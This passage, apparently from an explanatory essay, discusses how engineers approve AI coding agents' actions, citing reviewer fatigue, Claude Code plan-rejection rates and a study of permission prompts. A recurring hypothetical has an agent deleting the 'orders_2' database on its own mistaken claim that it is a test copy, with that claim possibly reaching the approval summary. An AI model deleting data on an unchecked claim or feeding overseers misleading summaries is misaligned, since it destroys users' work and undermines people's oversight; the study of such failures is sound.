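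The agents' code may have improved during those seven months, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. But the size of the changes stayed about the same, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. The reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because requests waited longer in a queue. Fatigue, growing workload and justified trust could each explain part of the trend.

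For the same reason, a record of past approvals is poor evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or pressure to deliver. If a system learned to approve deletions automatically because an engineer had approved the last hundred, it might be copying the engineer's inattention.

Claude Code users approve nearly all individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. They probably reject many of those plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% isn't a rate of detected mistakes. Still, if a plan includes the line "orders_2 is the test copy, so delete it", the engineer can dispute that claim before the agent does the work.

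Better prompts also help people understand what they are approving. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants answered 57.1% of the comprehension questions correctly after seeing a short description, and 81.7% after seeing the history arranged around the action's consequence. Hossain and colleagues warn that such a summary also gives people something new to trust. They tested only accurate summaries and suggest testing deliberately wrong ones next. That test would be close to the orders_2 case, because if the prompt's summary came from the agent's notes, the engineer would read that orders_2 was a test database.
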